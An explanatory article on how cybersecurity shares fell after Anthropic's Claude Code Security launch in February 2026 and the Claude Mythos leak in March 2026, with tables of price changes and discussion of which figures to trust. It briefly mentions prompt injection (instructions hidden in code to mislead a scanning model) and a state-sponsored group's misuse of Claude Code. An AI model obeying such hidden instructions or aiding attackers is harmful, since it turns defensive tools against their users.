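# The fall in cybersecurity stocks after the Claude Mythos leak of March 2026

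## What security companies sell and how their share prices are reported

Claude Mythos is a line of AI models from Anthropic, an American AI company. The public first heard of it in late March 2026, when leaked draft documents revealed an unreleased model that was supposedly far ahead of any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cybersecurity stocks fell the next day. They had also fallen in February, after Anthropic launched a smaller tool for checking code, and they fell again in April, after Anthropic officially announced Mythos. In May they rose steeply.

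Whether the falls were reasonable depends largely on what these companies sell. A few earn most of their revenue by finding security flaws, while the biggest earn most of theirs by stopping attacks on computers already in use. A model that is good at finding flaws could obviously take business from the first group, but it is less obvious why it should hurt a firewall maker.

### From flaw to patch

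Suppose a software maker sells an accounting program to ten thousand offices. The program opens invoices that arrive by email and reserves memory for a customer name of up to 100 characters, but it doesn't check whether the name fits. A much longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and if it is carefully written, it can make the computer run the sender's commands. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

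The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and the doctored invoice is an exploit, which takes advantage of that flaw. If a researcher finds the flaw first and tells the maker privately, the maker adds the check and sends out a patch, an update that replaces the faulty code. The flaw also receives a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

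Each office remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Some will take months, because they have forgotten about an old server or fear that an update will break something. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. If criminals had found the flaw before the researcher did, and sent their invoices while no patch existed, it would have been a zero-day, so called because the maker would have had zero days to prepare.

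### Products that find flaws

Software makers use application security products to check code while developers are writing it, or to test a program before release. A good one would flag that the accounting program never checks the length of the customer's name. Claude Code Security, which Anthropic launched in February 2026, is an application security tool. According to Trackinsight's *Anthropic’s Claude Security Tool Pressures Cybersecurity ETFs* (2026), it reviews large bodies of code, traces the logic from one component to another and proposes fixes for a person to approve. None of the ten companies in the table below earns most of its revenue from application security, though several have related products.

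Vulnerability management products serve the offices. Tenable's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that American listed companies file with the markets regulator, describes traditional vulnerability management as concentrating on flaws already in the public CVE catalogue. Tenable's scanner, Nessus, dates from 1998. In the invented case, it would show an office that fourteen of its machines still run the old accounting program, and other Tenable software would rank that flaw against the hundreds of others waiting for repair. Nessus would not normally have found the missing check before anyone else knew of it. "Finding vulnerabilities" can therefore mean either discovering a new flaw in code or locating a known one on a customer's machines, and the two are easily confused.

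The distinction is not exact. Tenable also sells a scanner that looks for weaknesses in customers' own web applications, and one edition of Nessus checks the code that sets up cloud servers while developers are still designing and building them. Qualys, a close competitor, sells a similar range of products. The site edgar.tools, which summarises company filings, lists vulnerability management, web application scanning, patching and some endpoint detection among them.

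Rapid7 sells both vulnerability management and intruder detection. Detection and response, which means watching customers' systems for intruders and dealing with them, supplies more than half of its $840 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its active subscriptions), according to Rapid7's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The rest includes exposure management, a newer industry term for vulnerability management with a broader scope.

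### Products that stop attacks

Runtime security protects systems while they run, whether or not anyone has found the flaws in them.

An endpoint is a device such as a laptop or a server. CrowdStrike installs one small program, a "sensor", on each endpoint. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026) describes how the sensor detects and blocks attacks in real time, even when the device is offline. The sensor detects attacks largely from how programs behave. It is suspicious, for example, if an accounting program suddenly opens a command window and starts downloading files, and the sensor can stop the program without any record of the missing length check. SentinelOne sells the same kind of product.

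Network products inspect the traffic between machines, so a firewall might block the doctored invoice before it reached anyone. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025) describes an add-on service for the company's firewalls that blocks exploits, including buffer overflows. In September 2026 the company's executives still described network security as its largest business. Fortinet offers more than 50 products, according to edgar.tools' *Fortinet, Inc*. Its best-known line is the FortiGate firewall, and Fortinet (2026) claims 55% of the firewall market by units. Zscaler filters customers' traffic in its own data centres instead of selling them a device. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery.

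Identity products, Okta's main business, control who may log in and what they may open. They matter because an intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and attributes this to intruders who work by hand with stolen credentials and legitimate tools. The figure may include attacks that began with a software flaw, since an intruder who broke in through one and then used legitimate tools would also count as malware-free. Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk, an identity specialist, and was welcoming its staff in February 2026, about five weeks before the Mythos leak.

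Cloud security protects the servers and applications that customers run in rented data centres. It involves both checking code for vulnerabilities and defending running systems. Palo Alto Networks advertises protection for applications from the writing of the code to daily operation. CrowdStrike's cloud products monitor running servers and help developers find vulnerabilities before release.

Both companies are platform vendors, which sell many connected products and try to persuade customers to drop their other suppliers. CrowdStrike alone offers 33 modules, so the table gives only each company's main business.

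| Company | Main products | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint, with cloud and identity | Stops attacks |
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | Stops attacks |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network, with security operations, cloud and identity | Stops attacks |
| Fortinet | Network, chiefly firewalls | Stops attacks |
| Zscaler | Network, delivered as a cloud service | Stops attacks |
| Cloudflare | Network, chiefly protection and delivery of websites | Stops attacks |
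| Okta | Identity | Controls access |
| Rapid7 | Detection and response; vulnerability management | Does both |
| Tenable | Vulnerability management | Finds known flaws |
| Qualys | Vulnerability management and patching | Finds known flaws and helps repair them |

People who follow the industry disagree about how much of its business is finding flaws. In April 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’*, an analysis in the trade magazine CRN, placed vulnerability management far down the list of what Zscaler, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks do. Trackinsight, a fund data provider, had written in February that a significant share of security spending has historically gone on identifying vulnerabilities and managing their repair, but neither source gave a figure.

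The sizes of the companies support CRN's picture, at least for shareholders. Outside investors' shares in CrowdStrike were worth about $109 billion at the end of July 2025. A month earlier, their shares in Tenable were worth about $4.1 billion and those in Rapid7 about $1.5 billion. If an AI model had made both smaller companies worthless, outside investors would have lost about $5.6 billion, roughly a twentieth of the value of their CrowdStrike shares. A large loss of value across the sector therefore has to come from the companies that stop attacks, such as CrowdStrike.

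### The two funds

Most reports on the episode measured "cybersecurity stocks" by the price of an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a basket of shares that trades on an exchange like a single share. If the shares in the basket fall by 5% on average, weighted by how much of each the fund holds, the fund also falls by about 5%.

The fund mentioned most often is the Global X Cybersecurity ETF (ticker BUG). It tracks an index of up to 40 companies that must each earn at least half their revenue from cybersecurity. The index gives larger companies larger weights, up to a cap, and resets the weights twice a year, according to a FactSet note on ETF Database (2026). On 27 February 2026, a month before the leak, the fund's largest holdings were Palo Alto Networks at 10.7%, Akamai (a company that delivers and protects websites) at 8.0%, Fortinet at 7.7%, Check Point (another firewall maker) at 6.1% and CrowdStrike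 at 5.5%, according to Stock Analysis' *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026).

Tenable made up 4.2% of BUG and was the only vulnerability-management specialist among the thirteen largest holdings. Because of the caps, its share was not far below that of CrowdStrike, a company more than twenty times its size. A 10% fall in Tenable would still take only about 0.4% off BUG, and even a fall to zero would take off less than 5%. When BUG drops sharply, investors are selling shares in companies that make firewalls and endpoint software.

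The fund's holdings also change, so comparing BUG in February with BUG in November partly compares two different baskets. Zscaler was its largest holding in August 2025, at 7.2%. By the end of February it was not among the top thirteen, though Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026) still counted it in the fund in May. In Global X's list for 25 November 2026, Zscaler was back up to 6.2%, level with Palo Alto Networks, whose weight had fallen from 10.7%. Okta and Cloudflare were now the largest holdings.

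The iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF (IHAK) holds a wider range of companies. It had about $1.3 billion in assets and 34 holdings at the start of December 2026, according to BlackRock's *iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF* (2026). Stock Analysis' *iShares Cybersecurity & Tech ETF (IHAK)* (2026) lists its largest holding in early March as Accton, a Taiwanese maker of network switches, at 6.4%. Clear Secure, best known for its identity checks at American airports, was second. Three US government contractors (CACI, SAIC and Booz Allen Hamilton) made up another 13%, and Calix, which supplies broadband companies, made up 4.3%. The fund also held Fortinet, SentinelOne, Okta and CrowdStrike in smaller proportions. There was little reason to think that a flaw-finding model would take business from a maker of network switches, so one would expect IHAK to move less than BUG on such news.

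### Which price

A share has several prices on any one day, and news stories quote whichever is available at the time of writing. American exchanges hold their regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time. Shares also trade before the session (premarket) and after it (after-hours), when there are far fewer buyers and sellers, so a modest order can move the price a lot. Headline percentages usually compare the latest price with the previous day's close.

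IHAK's trading on 27 November 2026 is an ordinary example. The fund had closed at $72.16 on Wednesday 25 November, the last session before the Thanksgiving holiday. According to Stock Analysis, it opened on the 27th at $72.69, up 0.7%. Its intraday low was $71.86, 0.4% below the previous close, and it finished at $74.61, a gain of 3.4% according to Trackinsight's *iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF* (2026). A reporter who filed at the low would have written that cybersecurity stocks were falling. All three percentages are correct, but only the closing one measures the change over the whole day.

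On a bad day, the error is usually to overstate the loss. The intraday low is the lowest price of the session, so a story that reports it as "the fall" will overstate the day's loss unless the share also closed there. Midday figures can err in either direction. For example, CRN wrote in its analysis on a Friday morning that security shares were "plunging further", with most of the session still to come. Such articles often stay online unchanged after the market has closed.

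After-hours percentage changes are also easy to misread, because they are measured from that day's close rather than the previous day's. On 5 August 2025 BUG closed at $33.57, down 2.4%, and by early evening Stock Analysis showed it up 1.1% at $33.95. The fund was still down 1.3% from the previous day's close.

ETFs also have a net asset value, which is the value of the fund's holdings per share. Global X calculates it for BUG once a day, normally at 4:00. It can differ from the closing price because the last trade may come slightly earlier and foreign markets close at different times. On 27 November, IHAK's net asset value rose 3.2% and its price rose 3.4% (iShares, 2026). The gap is too small to matter much here, but it explains why two reputable sources can give different figures for the same fund on the same day.

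Over longer periods, stock splits distort price comparisons more. CrowdStrike announced a four-for-one split in June 2026, which turned every old share into four new ones, each worth a quarter as much. In the weeks before 2 March, CrowdStrike had bought back some of its own shares at an average of $351.97, which is equivalent to $87.99 after the split. On 25 November the price was $209.30, more than double that adjusted figure. Without the adjustment, the same two prices would show a 41% loss.

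## February 2026: a code-scanning tool sets off the first fall

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released eleven plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office tasks. They adapted the agent to particular kinds of work, such as sales, marketing and data analysis. According to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, the legal plug-in reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell information and software to lawyers fell heavily. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, lost 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13% and LegalZoom nearly 20%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was down nearly 18% during the day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Goodman puts its loss at about 15%.

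The selling soon spread beyond legal publishers. The software companies in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion of market value in six trading days, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Malik (2026) reported in *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* that by 20 February the best-known software ETF had fallen 25% since the start of the year, while a fund tracking the whole S&P 500 was down only 0.2%.

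Investors had two main reasons to sell when Anthropic announced something. First, software companies had been able to think of Anthropic as a supplier of models for their own products, but with the plug-ins it seemed to be moving into applications and competing with them. Second, many software companies charge per user, so a customer that needs fewer staff buys fewer subscriptions. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, made this argument to Reuters and added that the speed of AI progress made long-term valuations harder to defend. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, was less convinced and told Reuters that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later".

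### What Claude Code Security does

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest large model, on Thursday 5 February. Before the release, its red team, which tests what attackers could do with its models, had Opus 4.6 look for flaws in open-source software in a sealed environment. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had standard tools, including debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed random input to software until something breaks), but no instructions on how to search. It found more than 500 serious flaws that nobody had reported before, and a team member or an outside researcher confirmed each one.

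Two of the published examples were buffer overflows, like the one in the invented accounting program. A third was in Ghostscript, a widely used program for handling PDF files. Fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing there, so Claude read the record of past changes to the code, found a flaw that way, and then looked for the same mistake elsewhere. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found another 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Experts have examined Firefox for years, so neglected code can't explain the February results.

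Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, that Anthropic acknowledged attackers could use the same ability. The head of the red team also told Axios that the company was considering new tools for defenders. Claude Code Security followed fifteen days later, on 20 February. Several reports, including Malik's and the CSIS assessment, credit this tool with finding the 500 flaws, but Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), attributes them to the team's work with Opus 4.6. People who followed the field had therefore known for two weeks what the model could do, and the news on 20 February was that Anthropic had turned it into a product.

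The product competes most directly with static analysis tools, which check code against a list of rules without running it. A rule can catch a password typed into the code or an outdated form of encryption, but it is much less useful when each line is fine by itself. For example, an accounting program might require a manager to approve the payments clerks enter, but if the programmers left that check out of one screen, a clerk could use it to approve their own payment. A general rule would probably miss this mistake, because it depends on what the program is supposed to do.

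A customer connects Claude Code Security to a repository, the online location where a team keeps its code, and asks for a scan. Claude reads the code, works out how the parts fit together and traces how data moves between them. It then tries to prove or disprove each suspected flaw, to remove false alarms. The remaining findings appear on a dashboard, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and an explanation in plain language. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), the user can press a "suggest fix" button to have Claude write a patch. A person must approve any change to the code.

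Anthropic offered the tool as a "limited research preview" to organisations on its Enterprise and Team plans, which had to apply, and promised faster, free access to maintainers of open-source projects. OpenAI had introduced a similar tool, Aardvark, about four months earlier, and Google's CodeMender came before that, according to *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester.

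### The two days of falls

The announcement came out at 1:00 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, and security shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). BUG closed down 4.9%, at its lowest level since November 2023, and lost another 5.0% on Monday.

| Company or fund | Main business | Friday 20 February | Monday 23 February |
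|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Software components for developers | −24.9% | no figure |
| SailPoint | Identity | −9.4% | −9% |
| Okta | Identity | −9.2% | more than −6% |
| Cloudflare | Network | −8.1% | more than −9% |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | about −8% | −9.9% |
| Zscaler | Network | −5.5% | nearly −10% |
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | −4.4% | more than −4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | −1.5% | −3% |
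| BUG | Fund | −4.9% | −5.0% |

Most of the Friday figures are from Calcalist's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app*. Those for JFrog and SentinelOne are from Globes' *JFrog tumbles 25% after launch of Claude Code Security* (2026), and Palo Alto's is from Suresh's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). The Monday falls are from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), except CrowdStrike's, which can be calculated exactly from its share prices.

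Other accounts give different numbers, nearly all because they use prices from different times. Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) records the first reports from Friday afternoon, when CrowdStrike was down by as much as 6.5% and BUG by 3.8%, but the shares had further to fall. Forrester puts Okta's loss at 8.3% because it measured from Friday's opening price of $81.05. Zacks' *Okta (OKTA) Sees a More Significant Dip Than Broader Market* (2026) gives Thursday's closing price as $81.80, and a fall from $81.80 to $74.29 is 9.2%. The difference is the 0.9% that Okta had lost by the opening bell, hours before Anthropic's announcement.

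SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026) wrongly reports that CrowdStrike lost more than 10% by Friday's close. The stock closed at $388.60, down about 8%.

On Monday CrowdStrike fell 9.85% to $350.33, according to Zacks' *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) Dips More Than Broader Market* (2026). (Prices here are from before the four-for-one split.) The most quoted figure, "around 11%", comes from a Reuters story, Singh's *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch* (2026), and was later repeated by CSIS. Marketlog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. (CRWD)* (2026) shows that this figure came from trading during the session, when the share touched $342.72, 11.8% below Friday's close, before recovering a little.

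Over the two days, CrowdStrike lost about 17% and BUG a little under 10%. The S&P 500 fell by only 1.0% on the Monday, so the wider market explains little of the drop. Outside security, IBM lost more than 13% that day after Anthropic described how Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM machines (Quinn, *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*).

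Trading was calmer on Tuesday, when CrowdStrike closed eight cents lower, according to Marketlog. BUG had closed at $24.30 on Monday, according to the market-data site Investing.com. On Wednesday it rose 2.5% to $24.98, as Motley Fool's *Global X Funds* (2026) shows. By Wednesday's close it had recovered about a quarter of its two-day loss.

### Whether the losses fit the product

If investors had sold the companies whose products most resembled Claude Code Security, those that check code should have fallen the most. JFrog's place in the ranking roughly fits that pattern. It stores and distributes the components developers use to build programs, and scans them for vulnerabilities. Bank of America's analysts thought the tool mainly challenged code scanners and named JFrog and GitLab, according to B2B News. GitLab, where developers keep and test their code, fell 8.7% between Friday's open and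 close.

Even so, a fall of a quarter in JFrog's share price looks large. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that Claude Code Security doesn't manage compiled software components in production, which is close to JFrog's main business. The investment bank Raymond James also thought the fall was exaggerated. JFrog's shares had more than doubled in 2025 and had lost 19.5% in 2026 before that Friday, so its investors may already have been nervous.

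CSIS names four companies whose core business the tool could severely damage: Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. All four were privately owned, so investors who wanted to bet against code scanning had to choose from the few listed companies that did something similar. This may partly explain why JFrog's stock fell so far.

Below JFrog, the ranking of the falls makes little sense. A better code scanner doesn't replace the identity products that Okta and SailPoint sell, yet on Friday both stocks fell about six times as far as Palo Alto Networks, which does sell some code checking. The pattern was no clearer on Monday, when Tenable, a vulnerability-management specialist, and Netskope, which sells network security much like Zscaler's, both fell 12%.

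Other things probably mattered more than the product. Palo Alto had published weak results earlier that week, and its shares fell more than 10% over the week but only 1.5% on Friday, perhaps because many of those who wanted to sell had already done so. The weekly figure is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's effect. Zacks put CrowdStrike's share price at 80 times expected annual earnings, against an industry average of about 40. Buyers at that price are paying mostly for profits many years away, which are the ones AI makes hardest to predict. Okta charges largely by the number of people who log in, so the fear that customers will employ fewer people applies to it directly. That fear would explain its fall better than anything in Claude Code Security, though this is a guess about the sellers' motives.

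### What analysts and the companies replied

Barclays told clients that the fall in security shares "seems incongruent". Its analysts saw the product as a developer tool, not as competition for any company they covered, including CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, SailPoint and Palo Alto, according to Suresh. Kothari called Monday's trading a continuation of a "panic-driven, narrative-led selloff", and pointed out that the tool can't detect an intruder or stop an attack in progress. Joseph Gallo of the investment bank Jefferies expected security companies to gain from AI, but thought conditions would get worse for them before its effect became clear.

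George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, asked Claude over the weekend to build a replacement for CrowdStrike. Claude answered that it couldn't, and Kurtz posted the exchange on LinkedIn. It was good publicity but weak evidence, since no chatbot was going to produce a rival company from one request, and investors were worried about the coming years. He made a better argument in a separate post, writing that "an AI capability that scans code does not replace the Falcon platform", which is CrowdStrike's set of products. SecureWorld also quotes Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto, as "confused" that the market saw AI as a threat. He said this on the company's earnings call, before Claude Code Security came out, so the market was already worried about AI by then.

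The CSIS assessment covers the tool's limits in the most detail. Claude Code Security reads source code before anyone runs it, so it can't easily determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a working system. Many break-ins begin with a badly configured server, a weak login process or a careless employee, none of which appears in the code. The model can also report flaws that don't exist, and it can process only a limited amount of code at once. An attacker might also hide instructions for the model in the code it is checking, which is called prompt injection. These concerns are reasonable, but neither CSIS nor Anthropic's announcement gives an error rate for Claude Code Security, so it is hard to know how much they matter in practice.

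CSIS concludes that investors confused checking code with security as a whole and overreacted. Forrester agrees about Okta and CrowdStrike, whose losses it calls "sentiment contagion", but thinks the damage to code-scanning companies was real. A company that already pays for Claude may not want to pay for a separate scanner, even a slightly better one. Forrester overstates the difference between CrowdStrike and the code-scanning companies when it writes that CrowdStrike doesn't analyse code. Some of CrowdStrike's cloud products do, though that is far from its main business.

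"Overreaction" seems right if Claude Code Security is considered alone. CSIS also cites the rebound as evidence, but that is less convincing because BUG had recovered only a quarter of its loss by Wednesday. Share prices also reflect what investors expect from later products. CSIS accepts that more capable AI could affect companies that this tool did not. Calcalist, whose article mocked the panic, said that a product that did threaten the industry might appear within weeks.

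The preview later became Claude Security, a public beta for Enterprise customers that runs on a newer model, Opus 4.7. In a press release about the launch, CrowdStrike described itself as one of the select security companies working with Opus 4.7.

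## 26 and 27 March 2026: the leak and the day's trading

CrowdStrike's shares recovered quickly from the February fall. They rose from $350.25 at the close on 24 February to $442.03 at the close on 11 March, higher than before Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. They then fell again, closing at $392.62 on Thursday 26 March, according to Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026). (These prices predate the four-for-one split.) The press had not yet reported anything about Claude Mythos.

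Fortune reported the leak on the evening of 26 March, in two articles by Beatrice Nolan. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) appeared at 10:25 p.m. New York time and dealt mainly with the leak itself. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) followed two minutes later and dealt with the model. The regular trading session had ended more than six hours earlier, so Friday's prices were the first to reflect the news.

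### How the drafts became public

Anthropic runs its blog on a content management system (CMS), an outside supplier's program that stores text, images and documents and turns them into web pages. The system treated every uploaded file as public unless someone set it to private. No published page linked to the unfinished posts, so visitors to Anthropic's website would not have come across them. But the file store behind the website required no login, so anyone with some technical knowledge could request information about its files and open them.

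Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels assessed it at Fortune's request and counted close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Many were leftover banners, logos and other images from old posts. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. A PDF described a two-day retreat at an eighteenth-century manor in the English countryside, where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude features. The claims about Mythos came from a draft blog post that already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was apparently preparing to launch the model.

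Fortune told Anthropic about the open store on Thursday, and the company shut off public access. A spokesperson blamed "human error" in configuring the CMS. The spokesperson said that Anthropic's AI tools had nothing to do with the error, and that the files did not involve customer data or the company's core systems. Other companies have made similar mistakes, including Apple, which revealed the names of new iPhones through a file on its website hours before their launch in 2018.

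In *Cyber stocks plunge after reportedly leaked document shows Anthropic is worried*, Kawa found it hard to trust a forecast of future cyberattacks from a company that had published its own secrets by accident. The jibe was fair, but the accident is poor evidence about the model. The CMS worked as designed, and somebody forgot to change a setting. CSIS had pointed out in February that many break-ins begin with this kind of mistake. AI may make such mistakes more damaging. Nolan notes that coding agents such as Claude Code can write scripts that search a whole store of exposed files for patterns a person might miss.

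### What Anthropic had written about the model

In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Claude Mythos, which it called by far the most powerful model it had ever developed. It also introduced the name Capybara for a new tier of models that were larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, its top tier until then. Nolan concluded that Mythos and Capybara appeared to be the same underlying model.

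Two claims about hacking alarmed investors most. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and it expected a wave of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The second claim is broader than many of Friday's headlines suggested, because it concerns the models that would follow Mythos, presumably including other companies' models. If that claim was right, Anthropic could not remove the danger by not releasing Mythos.

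Investors reading Fortune on Thursday night had little evidence for either claim beyond Anthropic's description of its own model in an unfinished post. Anthropic wrote that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but Nolan quotes no scores and describes no flaw that Mythos had found. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had reported more than 500 flaws and published some of them as examples.

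The claims were still plausible. Nolan notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and classified it as "high capability" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. Anthropic had also caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The models in both cases either predated Mythos or were ones Anthropic considered weaker. The draft was marketing, but Anthropic planned to restrict sales of the model because of the risk, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

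Anthropic confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", and called it a "step change" and the most capable model Anthropic had built. A small group of customers already had access. In the statements Nolan quotes, the spokesperson did not repeat the claims that Mythos was far ahead of every rival or that attackers were about to outpace defenders.

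Anthropic planned to let defenders use the model first. Organisations with early access would get "a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases", and Anthropic would share what it learned about the risks so that others could prepare. Kawa took this to mean that cybersecurity companies would get the model early, but nothing Fortune quoted from the draft identified who would be chosen, and the description could apply equally well to a bank or a software maker with code to protect. The difference could matter to shareholders, because a bank that used Mythos to find its own flaws might spend less on outside security products, while a security company with early access could build the model into its own.

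Investors also lacked most of what they would normally need to estimate lost sales. They knew that Mythos would cost more than Opus and was expensive for Anthropic to run, but they didn't know its price. They had no date for general release, only a statement that the model wasn't ready for one. Anthropic also hadn't described any security product, whereas companies had been able to apply for Claude Code Security and might have used it instead of a rival's tool.

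### Friday 27 March, hour by hour

Shares in security companies were falling before the exchanges opened. They fell further early in the session and recovered part of the loss during the morning, but most ended the day well below Thursday's close. The wider American market also fell. The figures in the table are changes from Thursday's close.

| Company or fund | Before the open | At the open | Low | 11:15 a.m. | Close |
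|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | n/a | −2.6% | −13.3% | −8.3% | −9.6% |
| Okta | −4.3% | n/a | n/a | n/a | more than −7% |
| Netskope | n/a | n/a | n/a | −6.3% | more than −7% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −4.6% | −5.6% | −8.2% | −5.5% | −6.0% |
| Zscaler | −4.7% | n/a | −9.5% | −5.6% | about −6% |
| SentinelOne | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | about −6% |
| CrowdStrike | −6.0% | −5.5% | −7.8% | −5.4% | −5.9% |
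| Fortinet | −4.0% | −1.7% | −5.7% | n/a | −3.5% |
| Cloudflare | −3.9% | n/a | −4.8% | n/a | −3.4% |
| BUG | −2.7% | n/a | −6.1% | n/a | −4.5% |

The first column comes from Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026). That article calls the prices both premarket and opening prices, but Digital Today reports the same figures as premarket. The lows for Zscaler and BUG come from Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026), and Cloudflare's low comes from Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, who relay Bloomberg's figures. The 11:15 prices come from Sharecast News (2026).

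The opening, lowest and closing figures for CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Tenable are calculated from their daily share prices. The closing figures for BUG and Cloudflare are Bloomberg's, as reported in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* (2026). Those for Okta, Netskope, Zscaler and SentinelOne come from Circlo, whose numbers match CNBC's. These four figures are rounded and may date from shortly before the close.

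Most of the day's fall in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto shares came before regular trading began. CrowdStrike opened 5.5% down and closed 5.9% down. Palo Alto opened 5.6% down and closed 6.0% down, according to Stoculator's *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026), and Stock Alarm (2026) lists the same prices. Investors who sold at the open therefore did only slightly better than those who sold at the close. Those who sold in early trading, when both shares were briefly down about 8%, did worst.

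Tenable, by contrast, fell mostly after the market opened. Stoculator's *Tenable Holdings, Inc. (TENB) NASDAQ* (2026) shows that it opened only 2.6% down, at $17.82, fell as low as $15.85 and closed at $16.54. It was not among the six companies, all larger, that Kawa listed as slumping in premarket trading. Perhaps investors first sold the best-known cybersecurity stocks and only later considered which companies made their money from vulnerabilities. The timing fits that explanation, but share prices alone can't establish why people sold.

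Fortinet shows how unreliable premarket prices can be. It was down 4.0% before the bell but opened only 1.7% down, which was its highest price of the day. It closed at $78.20, down 3.5%, according to Stoculator's *Fortinet, Inc. (FTNT) NASDAQ* (2026). Part of that loss reversed a 2.7% rise on Thursday, so Friday's close was only 0.9% below Wednesday's.

The order of the losses made slightly more sense than in February. Tenable, which specializes in finding vulnerabilities, fell the most, and Fortinet and Cloudflare, which mainly block attacks on running systems, had among the smallest losses. But Okta, an identity company, fell almost as much as Tenable, which made as little sense as its fall in February.

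Trading was also lighter than on 23 February, at least in the largest companies. Investors traded about 6 million CrowdStrike shares on 27 March, two and a half times as many as the day before but fewer than the 15 million traded on 23 February, when the price fell by nearly 10%. They traded about 11 million Palo Alto shares, compared with 21 million on 23 February, but the price fell by 6.0% rather than 3%. The February fall may have been smaller because Palo Alto's shares had already dropped the week before, after weak results.

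### Which figures to trust

Many accounts of the day say CrowdStrike fell 7% and Fortinet 3%, figures that almost certainly come from premarket trading. AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear* lists CrowdStrike down 7%, Palo Alto 6%, Zscaler 4.5%, and Okta, SentinelOne and Fortinet about 3% each. A second AllMind summary gives the same figures and mentions that US stock futures had ticked lower, which reporters usually quote before the exchanges open. Daily price records begin at 9:30, so they can't confirm the exact minute.

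CrowdStrike lost 5.9% on the day, not the 7% given in the early figures. The early figure of 3% for Fortinet was close to its final loss of 3.5%, but only by luck, since the price moved a good deal in between. Webull's *Fortinet Stock Falls As Anthropic AI Leak Pressures Cybersecurity Stocks* reported it down 3.62% on Friday afternoon. The early figures were least accurate for Okta and SentinelOne, which went on to lose at least twice as much. In those figures, the losses were concentrated in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, but by the close they were much more evenly spread.

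Maliarenko and Saifutdinova give 6.1% as the BUG fund's fall on 27 March, but that was its intraday low. Wallstreetcn reported that the loss had narrowed to about 4% by the end of the morning, and it was 4.5% at the close, according to both VPN Central and AllMind's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model*.

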